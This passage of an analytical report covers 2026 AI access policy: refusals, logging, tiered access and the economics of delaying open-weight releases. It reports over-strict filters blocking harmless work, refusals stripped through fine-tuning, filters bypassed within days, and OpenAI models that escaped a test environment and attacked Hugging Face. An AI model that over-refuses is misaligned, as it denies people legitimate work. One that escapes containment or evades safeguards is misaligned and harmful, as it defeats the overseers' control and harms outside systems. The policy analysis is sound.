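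Blocking an account is the simplest change, but the account's owner may not be the person misusing it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. Blocking such an account stops the thief but may also interrupt the company's work until it gets new credentials.

#### Refusals

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its filters passed many questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that, by Anthropic's count, this happened in under 5% of sessions. Some safeguards initially gave users no notice. After developers objected, Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong tradeoff and moved to a visible switch, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public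 Mythos-Class Model*. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that hidden filters can mislead people about how well a model performs. The visible switch helped later users but could not correct conclusions people had already drawn from affected answers.

Anthropic loosened the refusals twelve weeks later. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that programmers using Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards. The biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities but may not write exploits, which are programs that use a vulnerability to break in. Requests for exploits and penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) still go to an Opus model.

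If these figures are right, the original filters blocked a lot of harmless work. The figures don't show whether more harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says only that the tests it ran or commissioned found no evidence of a critical jailbreak.

#### Tools and fine-tuning

Limits on tools matter more as people supervise models less. Toh and Jain propose a scale of autonomy:

- **Level 0:** the model only answers prompts.
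- **Level 1:** it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming.
- **Level 2:** it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- **Level 3:** it works for long periods with authority to act in outside systems.
- **Level 4:** it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is itself deployed.

A provider can move a model down this scale in minutes by removing a tool or adding an approval step. But if the model has already deleted a customer's database at level 3, restoring the data will require a backup.

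Toh and Jain also cite an experiment in which researchers used a provider's own fine-tuning interface to remove a closed model's trained refusals. They point out that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the result. This helps only if the provider notices in time. Screening the customer's training examples isn't enough, because harmless data can also weaken refusals. Testing each customised version before the customer may use it should catch more, but it takes time and money.

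Customers bear the risk that a provider will withdraw a version they depend on. OpenAI is scheduled to shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, and fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave six months' notice. Customers who fine-tuned these models still have their training examples but not the adjusted weights, so they have to train and test a replacement. A company that had fine-tuned an open-weight model could keep using it.

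### Opening first or restricting first

Suppose a new hosted model turns out to be good at writing exploits. If the provider opened it to everyone at launch, events might go like this:

1. Anyone with an account can use the model. Businesses start building on it, and attackers start collecting exploits.
2. Somebody notices the ability and tells the provider.
3. The provider refuses such requests, or limits them to vetted users. Security teams that relied on the model lose a working tool while they apply for access.
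4. The exploits remain usable until the owners of the affected software fix the flaws.

A provider that started with a restricted launch would have gone through different steps:

1. A few vetted organisations get the model, and everyone else waits.
2. These organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. Exploits can still escape through a dishonest employee or a stolen password.
3. The provider builds safeguards and opens a version with them to the public.
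4. It approves more people for the less restricted version and removes refusals that prove unnecessary.

If a provider opens access broadly first, much of the harm falls on people who had no say, including victims of attacks, who may never have used the model. Restricting access first reduces the provider's sales and delays access for everyone outside the chosen group. A small software firm might spend months exposed to flaws that a larger competitor has already fixed. But widening access later is much easier than restricting it, because it takes nothing away from existing users.

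A provider also learns less from a restricted launch than it might hope. Vetted defenders have little reason to attack safeguards meant for the public, so the public release is still partly a test of them.

#### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Ubergizmo (2026) reports that the company and its partners had by then spent over 1,000 hours on testing to develop its new filters. Researchers at Amazon nevertheless found a way round them within days, which led to the June shutdown.

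The restricted stage may not have been watertight either. Ubergizmo also says that cybercriminals got into Mythos before its official release.

Anthropic has kept the two levels of access since. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, and Anthropic offers it through one programme for cyber defence and another for the life sciences. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refused advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned wider access for approved users. Both companies can thus widen access for one group at a time while keeping the refusals for everyone else.

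### Logs and the 30-day rule

A log is a stored copy of what users asked and what the model answered. Providers can switch logging on or off at any time, but either choice can have permanent effects. If a provider kept no logs, nobody can recover them when misuse comes to light later. If it did keep logs, it can delete its own copies but not any that an intruder has taken.

Before Fable 5, some business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Forrester notes that this overrode these agreements. The rule also applied to customers who used the models through a cloud company. Some had to change their settings, and those with zero retention on Microsoft's Azure needed a separate subscription. Consumer accounts were unaffected because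 Anthropic already stored their chats.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. A filter that checks each prompt separately can miss the pattern. Espionage campaigns can also be split into many innocent-looking tasks across several accounts.

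By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open those that automated systems have flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data.

Suppose an attacker used the model from 1 July and the provider discovered this on 15 August. If the provider deleted logs after 30 days, those from the first half of July would be gone unless something had flagged them. If it kept no logs, investigators would have nothing from the provider. Keeping logs for a year would have preserved the evidence, but an intruder could have stolen a year of every customer's conversations instead of about a month.

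#### Moving the logs to the customer

Many businesses in regulated industries struggled to use models that required data retention. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets these businesses keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still search the data for misuse, but they send warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

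The headline of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the concession. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still set a default minimum retention period of 30 days. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system was ready, but Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw that option.

The new system suits a bank whose credentials have been stolen, because the bank's staff will want to stop the thief. It works less well when the customer is the wrongdoer, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic can reduce that problem by choosing carefully who is eligible. Under the temporary arrangement, if a customer used Fable 5.1 with zero retention in October and kept no logs, nobody will be able to reconstruct those conversations, even if the permanent system later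 works perfectly.

Training on users' data can have lasting effects too. Anthropic removes a deleted consumer chat from its storage within 30 days. But if the user has allowed training, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. Deleting that copy does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

### A tiered proposal and its errors

Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify which of their three access tiers a system belongs to. The tiers differ mainly in what users must reveal about themselves:

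- **AI for Learning** covers systems whose abilities the developer has deliberately limited. Anyone may use them anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
- **AI for Exploration** is for research and business use below the frontier. Users register, and identity checks and monitoring become stricter as capability rises.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is only for vetted organisations with a legitimate need. The operator records all use and can revoke access, and nobody may publish the weights.

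A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the seriousness of harm in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(t_capability, t_autonomy, t_domain, t_usage).

Calling a powerful system educational therefore can't lower its tier. This rule is simple and hard to game, but it could shut out many people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as built for long-running work as an agent, which would probably put it at level 3 on the autonomy scale. Toh and Jain say that this level pushes a system toward the top tier, even if its other abilities would place it in the middle one. A student who wanted help debugging a program, a harmless request, would then have to use a weaker model.

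Anthropic sorts requests to the same model, so a student can use Fable 5.1 and only someone who wants an exploit needs approval for Mythos 5.1. This excludes fewer people than tiered access, but it depends on filters that a clever user may get past. Tiered access depends less on filters and more on vetting users, which is also error-prone.

#### Shutting out the wrong people

In a hypothetical example of the tradeoff, 100,000 people apply to use a powerful model and 100 of them intend harm.

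| | Looser check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants wrongly rejected | 5% (4,995 people) | 20% (19,980 people) |
| Harmful applicants wrongly admitted | 10% (10 people) | 2% (2 people) |

The stricter check keeps out eight more harmful users and 14,985 more legitimate ones. It is worthwhile only if the average harmful user would do more than about 1,900 times as much damage as the average legitimate user would gain. That seems plausible for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but much less plausible for one that writes slightly better scam emails.

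Real checks can also use a poor criterion. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. Even a trustworthy security team at a Portuguese hospital could not use it. An organisation's country is easy to verify but is weak evidence of what its staff intend to do. Checking the organisation also doesn't stop a thief who logs in with an approved employee's password. Toh and Jain accept that tiers will not eliminate misuse.

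A provider can later admit a researcher it wrongly rejected, who will have lost some months of work, but banning a wrongly admitted attacker doesn't reverse the victims' losses. This is a good reason to be stricter about the most dangerous abilities and to give approved users only what they need. For Mythos 5, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a few biologists but keep the cyber ones, according to CMOtech UK. A mistaken approval would then expose fewer dangerous abilities.

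### Why a reversible default can be hard to change

Although OpenAI could have stopped supplying the code editor Cursor in an afternoon, it gave eleven weeks' notice, extended the deadline and then reversed its decision.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November. It said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Until then, Cursor could keep using existing OpenAI models but would get no new ones, including Astra.

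The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but the companies have given few details about these protections. They have not disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

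The contract slowed OpenAI from the start. It allowed OpenAI to cancel only within a limited period after a change of ownership, so OpenAI might have lost that right by waiting to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI then chose the longest notice the contract provided, for the developers' sake. If its suspicion of SpaceX was right, that choice allowed 76 more days of possible misuse.

Cursor's users had built products and habits around the old arrangement. They could have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts to the editor, but Popular AI (2026) warned in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that several of the editor's most convenient features depended on access supplied through Cursor.

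Money may also have mattered. Clubic relays TechCrunch's speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX wanted to protect an expensive purchase. Neither company has confirmed this. OpenAI credits technical progress by the two teams, so the new protections may have resolved its original objection. Outsiders can't judge how much difference the protections made without knowing their details.

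Customers' expectations can also lead a provider to apply a new rule only to new customers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic banned a known distillation technique in which a user edits earlier parts of a conversation while preserving Claude's previous reasoning. At first, the ban covered only API accounts created on or after launch day, because applying it to everyone immediately would have broken some customers' software. Anyone already using the technique through an older account could therefore continue for a time.

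Anthropic said the ban would cover all accounts for future models. Introducing a stricter rule with a new model is a sensible compromise, because customers already have to retest their software when they switch. But the old model keeps its weakness for as long as the provider offers it under the old rule.

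## The value of waiting before an irreversible release

A developer can't withdraw model weights once it has published them, whereas a provider that sets default access too loosely can tighten it the next day. Waiting until it knows more would help the developer get the release decision right the first time, but delay has drawbacks, and another developer may publish something similar in the meantime.

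### What a cost-benefit sum leaves out

Economists met this problem in the 1970s while studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, looked at irreversible development of a natural area when information about its consequences would arrive later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner could postpone such a road and still build it the next year, but could not restore the old forests after building it.

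An ordinary cost-benefit analysis of whether to build on forested land compares the expected value of building now with that of preserving the forest for good. It omits the choice to wait, learn more and then decide. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

Option value is the benefit of keeping the choice open until more is known. Environmental economists usually call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept based on dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model with two periods. Let θ be the fact that the planner will learn before the second period, and let B(0, θ) and B(1, θ) be the benefits in that period without and with development. The option value is

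E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The left-hand term is the average result for a planner who learns θ and then picks the better choice. The right-hand term is the average result for a planner who must choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because a planner who knows θ can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. But it can be zero, and OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses that delay gains nothing if no useful information will arrive.

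### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing now brings an immediate benefit of 10. The model then turns out to be either safe, with probability 0.8, and brings a further benefit of 40, or harmful, with probability 0.2, and causes harm of 200. These numbers are invented, and they count effects on everyone, not just the developer's profits.

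| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 | 2 |
| Wait, but learn nothing | The later release would be worth 32 − 40 = −8, so the developer never publishes | 0 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0.8 × 40 | 32 |
| Host the model while learning the truth, then publish only if safe | 6 + 0.8 × 40 | 38 |

Waiting to learn whether publishing would be harmful has an expected value of 32, compared with 2 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. By waiting, the developer gives up the early 10 but avoids a one-in-five chance of losing 200. A developer that compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish now.

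Fisher's formula gives an option value of 32 here, which is the gain from learning if the developer has already decided not to publish now. The OECD would subtract 2, the value of immediate release, which leaves 30. The OECD's figure is more useful for a release decision because it is the most the developer should be prepared to lose by waiting.

Hosting adds 6 because people can use the model in the meantime. The total of 38 assumes that the provider can stop any harm during this period. If a harmful model would cause damage k before the provider switched it off, hosting would be worth 38 − 0.2k, which is better than keeping the model private only if k is below 30. Fable 5's three days online suggest that k can be small for a closely watched model. But anyone who stole the weights during the hosting period could cause the full loss of 200.

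### Rivals and imperfect tests

The example so far assumes that nobody else can release an equivalent model. Suppose instead that a rival does so during the wait with probability q, whatever the developer decides. If the model is harmful, the world then suffers the loss of 200 anyway. The value of waiting falls by 0.2 × 200 × q, to

32 − 40q.

This is more than 2 only if q is below 0.75. With the extra 6 from hosting, the threshold rises to 0.9.

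The threshold depends on the assumption that a rival's release would come too late to provide the early benefit of 10. If the rival published on the same day and provided the same benefit, waiting would be worth 32 − 30q, which is never below 2. A developer certain that its rival would do so would then have no reason to hurry, because its own decision would change nothing. The argument that someone else will release the model anyway is therefore a reason to stop worrying about one's own release, but it is a reason to release early only if doing so brings a benefit that the rival's release would not.

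Tests may also fail to reveal the truth. Suppose they catch a share r of harmful models, never reject a safe one, and the developer publishes whenever the model passes. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 × (1 − r) = −8 + 40r,

which beats immediate release only if r is above 0.25. That sounds easy, but a test that people can defeat by fine-tuning the published weights may have a low r. False alarms raise the bar further. If the tests also rejected 10% of safe models, r would have to exceed 0.33.

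Competition and imperfect tests together reduce the value of waiting more than either does alone. If q and r are independent, waiting is worth −8 + 40r(1 − q). This is 12 when q is 0.5 and the tests are perfect, or when r is 0.5 and there is no rival. When both are 0.5, it is 2, no better than publishing now. A developer that expects competition therefore needs good tests soon.

### How far open models trail closed ones

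For a developer with a model at the closed frontier, the best public evidence on q is how long open-weight models take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that they lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combined results from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

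That definition of catching up is fairly generous, because the open model had to beat the older leader in only 5% of resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag grew to six months. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the general lag has not clearly shrunk.

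Misuse depends more on particular abilities than on general capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that open models trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from June matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks against a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute trusts the longer tests less because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

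Other estimates are close to these. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 16 October result that puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind. The index used different tests from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it also doesn't support the idea that the gap is steadily closing.

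The apparent lag between models can depend on the benchmark. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone would suggest no lag, but both models beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop working exploits. Z.AI made the comparison itself.

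In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, so a few months of exclusive control still has some value. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) treats the progress of open models as a reason to stop arguing over access to one closed model, which goes further than this result supports.

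#### From a lag to a probability

The value of q depends on both the lag and how long the developer waits. As a rough illustration, suppose that a rival's equivalent model has the same chance of appearing each month until it does. Then q after T months is 1 − e^(−T/L), where L is the average time until the model appears. The table sets L to four months (Epoch AI's general figure) and to 6.5 months (the middle of its October range for cyber).

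| Length of the wait | q if L = 4 | Value of waiting | q if L = 6.5 | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.53 | 10.9 | 0.37 | 17.2 |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 7.9 |
| 12 months | 0.95 | −6.0 | 0.84 | −1.7 |

With these numbers, waiting is worth more than the 2 from immediate release if the delay is shorter than about five and a half months when L is 4, or about nine months when L is 6.5. A three-month testing programme looks well worth it. A year of study would need to bring some other benefit, such as improved defences, to be worthwhile.

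A rival's model is probably unlikely to appear in the first week and increasingly likely to appear after several months, which makes short waits more valuable than the table suggests. Hosting the model could shorten the time before a rival's appears, because rivals can train on its answers. China's proposed licences could lengthen that time if officials used them to hold releases back, although they have promised automatic approval.

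If a developer's model is the best only among open ones, the value of waiting depends on its lead over the next open developer, which may be very small, rather than on the lag. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks at its release in mid-June. Kimi K3 outperformed it, according to The Decoder, and Moonshot had scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for late July. If Z.AI had held GLM-5.2 back to deny people its cyber skills, it might have delayed access to such skills by about six weeks.

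These figures all measure cyber abilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them, so a developer worried about pathogens would need its own estimate of q.

### What defenders can do with a few months

A short lag between closed and open models means one developer can't keep an ability out of circulation for long, but waiting may still make the eventual release less harmful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

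In the example, suppose a rival is certain to publish, so q = 1. Waiting is then worth 32 − 40 = −8. But if defenders use the delay to halve the damage from a harmful model, from 200 to 100, the expected loss falls to 20 and waiting is worth 12. Waiting breaks even if they reduce the damage by a quarter. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even when it doesn't prevent a harmful model from being published, provided defenders use the time to reduce the damage.

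Defenders have reason to hurry. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests published on 1 December in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

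If open models continued to lag by 4 to 7 months, one with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and in its earlier analysis AISI declined to predict whether open models would match even the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Attackers would also pay less than early users of closed models did. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models it resembled.

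Flaws that are found and fixed during a delay still endanger users who haven't received the fixes. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before the corrected version reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software company that uses the delay to publish hundreds of fixes but distributes them slowly could give attackers a list of targets. Six months is very little time to update a hospital's old equipment, though it is plenty for a web browser.

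Delaying a release helps defenders only if they can use the closed model or at least learn what it can do. A developer that keeps both the model and its test results secret gives them very little to prepare with.

### When any one developer can release

Treating q as a fixed number hides how it arises. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, in which several well-intentioned people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it.

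Suppose five developers hold equivalent models, and publishing any of them would have a value of −8. None of the developers knows this. Each estimates the value independently, with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly publish about 21% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 70%. The highest of the five estimates would average close to +4, so the developer that publishes may believe it is doing good.

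The unilateralist's curse is much more serious for open weights than for hosted models. An overoptimistic provider can switch off a hosted model if the developers that decided to wait turn out to be right. But if one developer out of five publishes its weights, neither it nor the other four can reverse the release.

Bostrom and his colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give weight to the judgement of others who could also act. If the five developers averaged their estimates and released the model only if the average was positive, the chance of a mistaken release would drop to about 4%. In practice, the benefit would be smaller, because developers rely on many of the same tests and so tend to make the same mistakes. These shared mistakes also weaken the curse, so the chance of a mistaken release when each developer decides alone would be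 lower than 70%.

By the same arithmetic, q rises quickly with the number of rivals. Five rivals that each have an independent 24% chance of releasing bring q to about 0.75. If each developer releases because it thinks q is too high for waiting to help, their releases make q high. An agreement to wait could lower q, but only if it covers nearly everyone able to release.

Giving every developer a veto would cause the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic developer would block releases worth making. But a mistaken veto is easier to reverse than a mistaken release.

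### Where the model breaks down

Whether to wait depends heavily on the probability that a particular model will cause severe harm, which nobody knows. If that probability is p, publishing now is worth 50 − 240p in the example and waiting for perfect information is worth 40 − 40p, so waiting is better only if p is above 5%. Two people who put p at 2% and 20% could agree about everything else and still reach opposite conclusions. The OECD points out that waiting may help people estimate this probability, so the approach still has some use when the starting figure is a guess.

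The classic result also assumes that information arrives whether or not the developer acts, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls "independent learning". This assumption fits internal tests and research by others fairly well, but it fits badly where the best evidence comes from thousands of outsiders adapting the published weights. A developer can learn something from hosting the model and from giving selected researchers the weights, but it may have to publish the weights to discover what a large community can do with them. If so, the developer cannot gain all of the 32 by waiting, however long it waits.

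A developer could also make a partial release, such as a smaller model or one without its virology knowledge. When people can choose how large an irreversible step to take, uncertainty does not always favour a smaller one. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty favours the smaller step in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

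Delay can itself cause irreversible losses. The OECD cites climate change, where waiting to act avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Delaying an open model might mean that a hospital that can't send patient data to a provider goes without its help, or that a security team finds a flaw too late. In the numerical example, waiting stops being worthwhile if such losses exceed 30. They would matter most for a model with large, well-understood benefits and a small chance of serious harm, and much less for one whose users can get by with a hosted version for three months.

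Disagreements about the size of the harms and benefits may matter more than the option value. The OECD cites research by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but the result depended far more on how they valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The result in the example similarly depends on the assumed harm of 200. If the harm were 20, publishing now would be worth 38, while waiting for perfect information would still be worth only 32.

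## Arguments for and against an irreversible open release

Almost nobody in the debate over open-weight models claims that a developer can undo a release, but people disagree about whether irreversibility is a good reason to hold back a capable model. In July 2026 the disagreement became a public quarrel among the largest American AI companies.

### The quarrel of July 2026

Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that White House official Michael Kratsios said the government had evidence that Moonshot AI had distilled American models to build its open-weight model, Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that distill American models. Many people in the industry feared a ban on open-weight models.

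The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Reports differ on how many organisations signed, mainly because the list kept growing. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* counts 25 on the first day, ComplexDiscovery found 77 by the following Tuesday, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 on 2 August. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists 273. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed after the first day, but Anthropic did not.

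Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why in a statement published on 27 July. Critics had accused the company of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has. Open weights have little to do with that risk, since such a government could keep its best model secret.

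Both sides have money at stake. NDTV points out that open models need chips, most of which Nvidia sells, and that Meta earns its money from advertising and can afford to give models away. A company that sells access to a closed model would give away its product by publishing the weights. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

The letter concedes that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Its signatories and Amodei therefore agree that release is irreversible but draw different conclusions from this.

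### Errors that nobody can correct

A mistaken release is permanent, and its damage may reach countries that had no say in the decision. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda written by AI scientists from several countries, describes managing open-weight misuse as a shared international interest.

Amodei's best example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right about that gap, people would die before defences were ready.

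The usual reply is that the developer is only one of several parties that can prevent harm. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) mentions banks that block suspicious payments, security companies that fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers that control the materials for dangerous weapons. This is a good answer for fraud and much ordinary hacking, but it is weaker for biology, because somebody has to build those defences before the model comes out.

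People who favour openness also cite the lack of evidence so far that open-weight models cause catastrophic harm. In *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his website dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, wrote that by July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made such harm much easier, but he thought one was only a matter of time. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety.

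A record of open releases without a catastrophe can still leave room for an unacceptable risk. Suppose developers had openly released 100 comparable models without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% level of confidence, that record would rule out only a risk above about 3% per release, because 0.97^100 is about 5%. A 3% chance of mass casualties is far more than most people would accept. The record would also be very weak evidence about the next model if that model could do things the first 100 could not.

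### Abilities found after release

Tests before release are meant to prevent such mistakes, but developers are often unsure what their own models can do. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models had crossed a danger threshold. These safeguards would have come too late if the developers had already published the weights.

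After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results within weeks by running older open-weight models in parallel on the same code. The R Street Institute, which favours openness, cites this to argue that restricting one model does not contain an ability. But if the results are sound, they also show that models already in circulation could do more in combination than people had realised when each was released. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argues that unless developers and governments make substantial progress on standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

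Hosted models can also have undiscovered abilities, and outsiders with a model's weights may find such abilities sooner than the provider's own staff would. This is an advantage of open release, but once the weights are public, defenders can use the discovery only to prepare for what other people may do.

Amodei thinks testing should determine whether open models pose a greater risk, and that nobody should decide this in advance. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is in some tension with his own observation that developers cannot withdraw weights. Tests give only a lower bound on a model's dangerous capabilities, so a developer that releases a model after it narrowly passes is relying on nobody finding a better way to elicit them. The Singapore Consensus partly addresses this by calling for worst-case tests before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. Amodei does not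 say in his statement how large a safety margin an open model should need.

### Misuse that nobody can watch

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its use or ban accounts, as a host can. Even AI Frontiers, which opposes most restrictions, accepts that the access controls and filters at OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower some risks. Bengio and colleagues add that wrongdoers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models that providers' controls would otherwise make harder to find.

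The lack of monitoring also makes the evidence on misuse harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues say that the growing number of open models makes their spread, use and effects difficult to understand. A provider that reports no serious misuse of a hosted model has at least looked for it. When nobody reports misuse of downloaded weights, there may have been none, or nobody may have been able to see it.

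The industry letter replies that closed models can also be breached, misused or fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Events that month support this claim. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, it did not know which AI model had carried out the attack. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment. A provider that can monitor its models may therefore still fail to notice what they are doing in time, though being able to monitor them is better than not.

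### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds little risk if scammers already write good ones. In the method that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, an analyst identifies a threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then assesses how much risk an open model adds and how hard that added risk is to defend against. Most of the studies they reviewed had left this comparison incomplete.

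In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much gpt-oss would add to malicious capabilities, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. It compared gpt-oss with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was behind the leading closed models.

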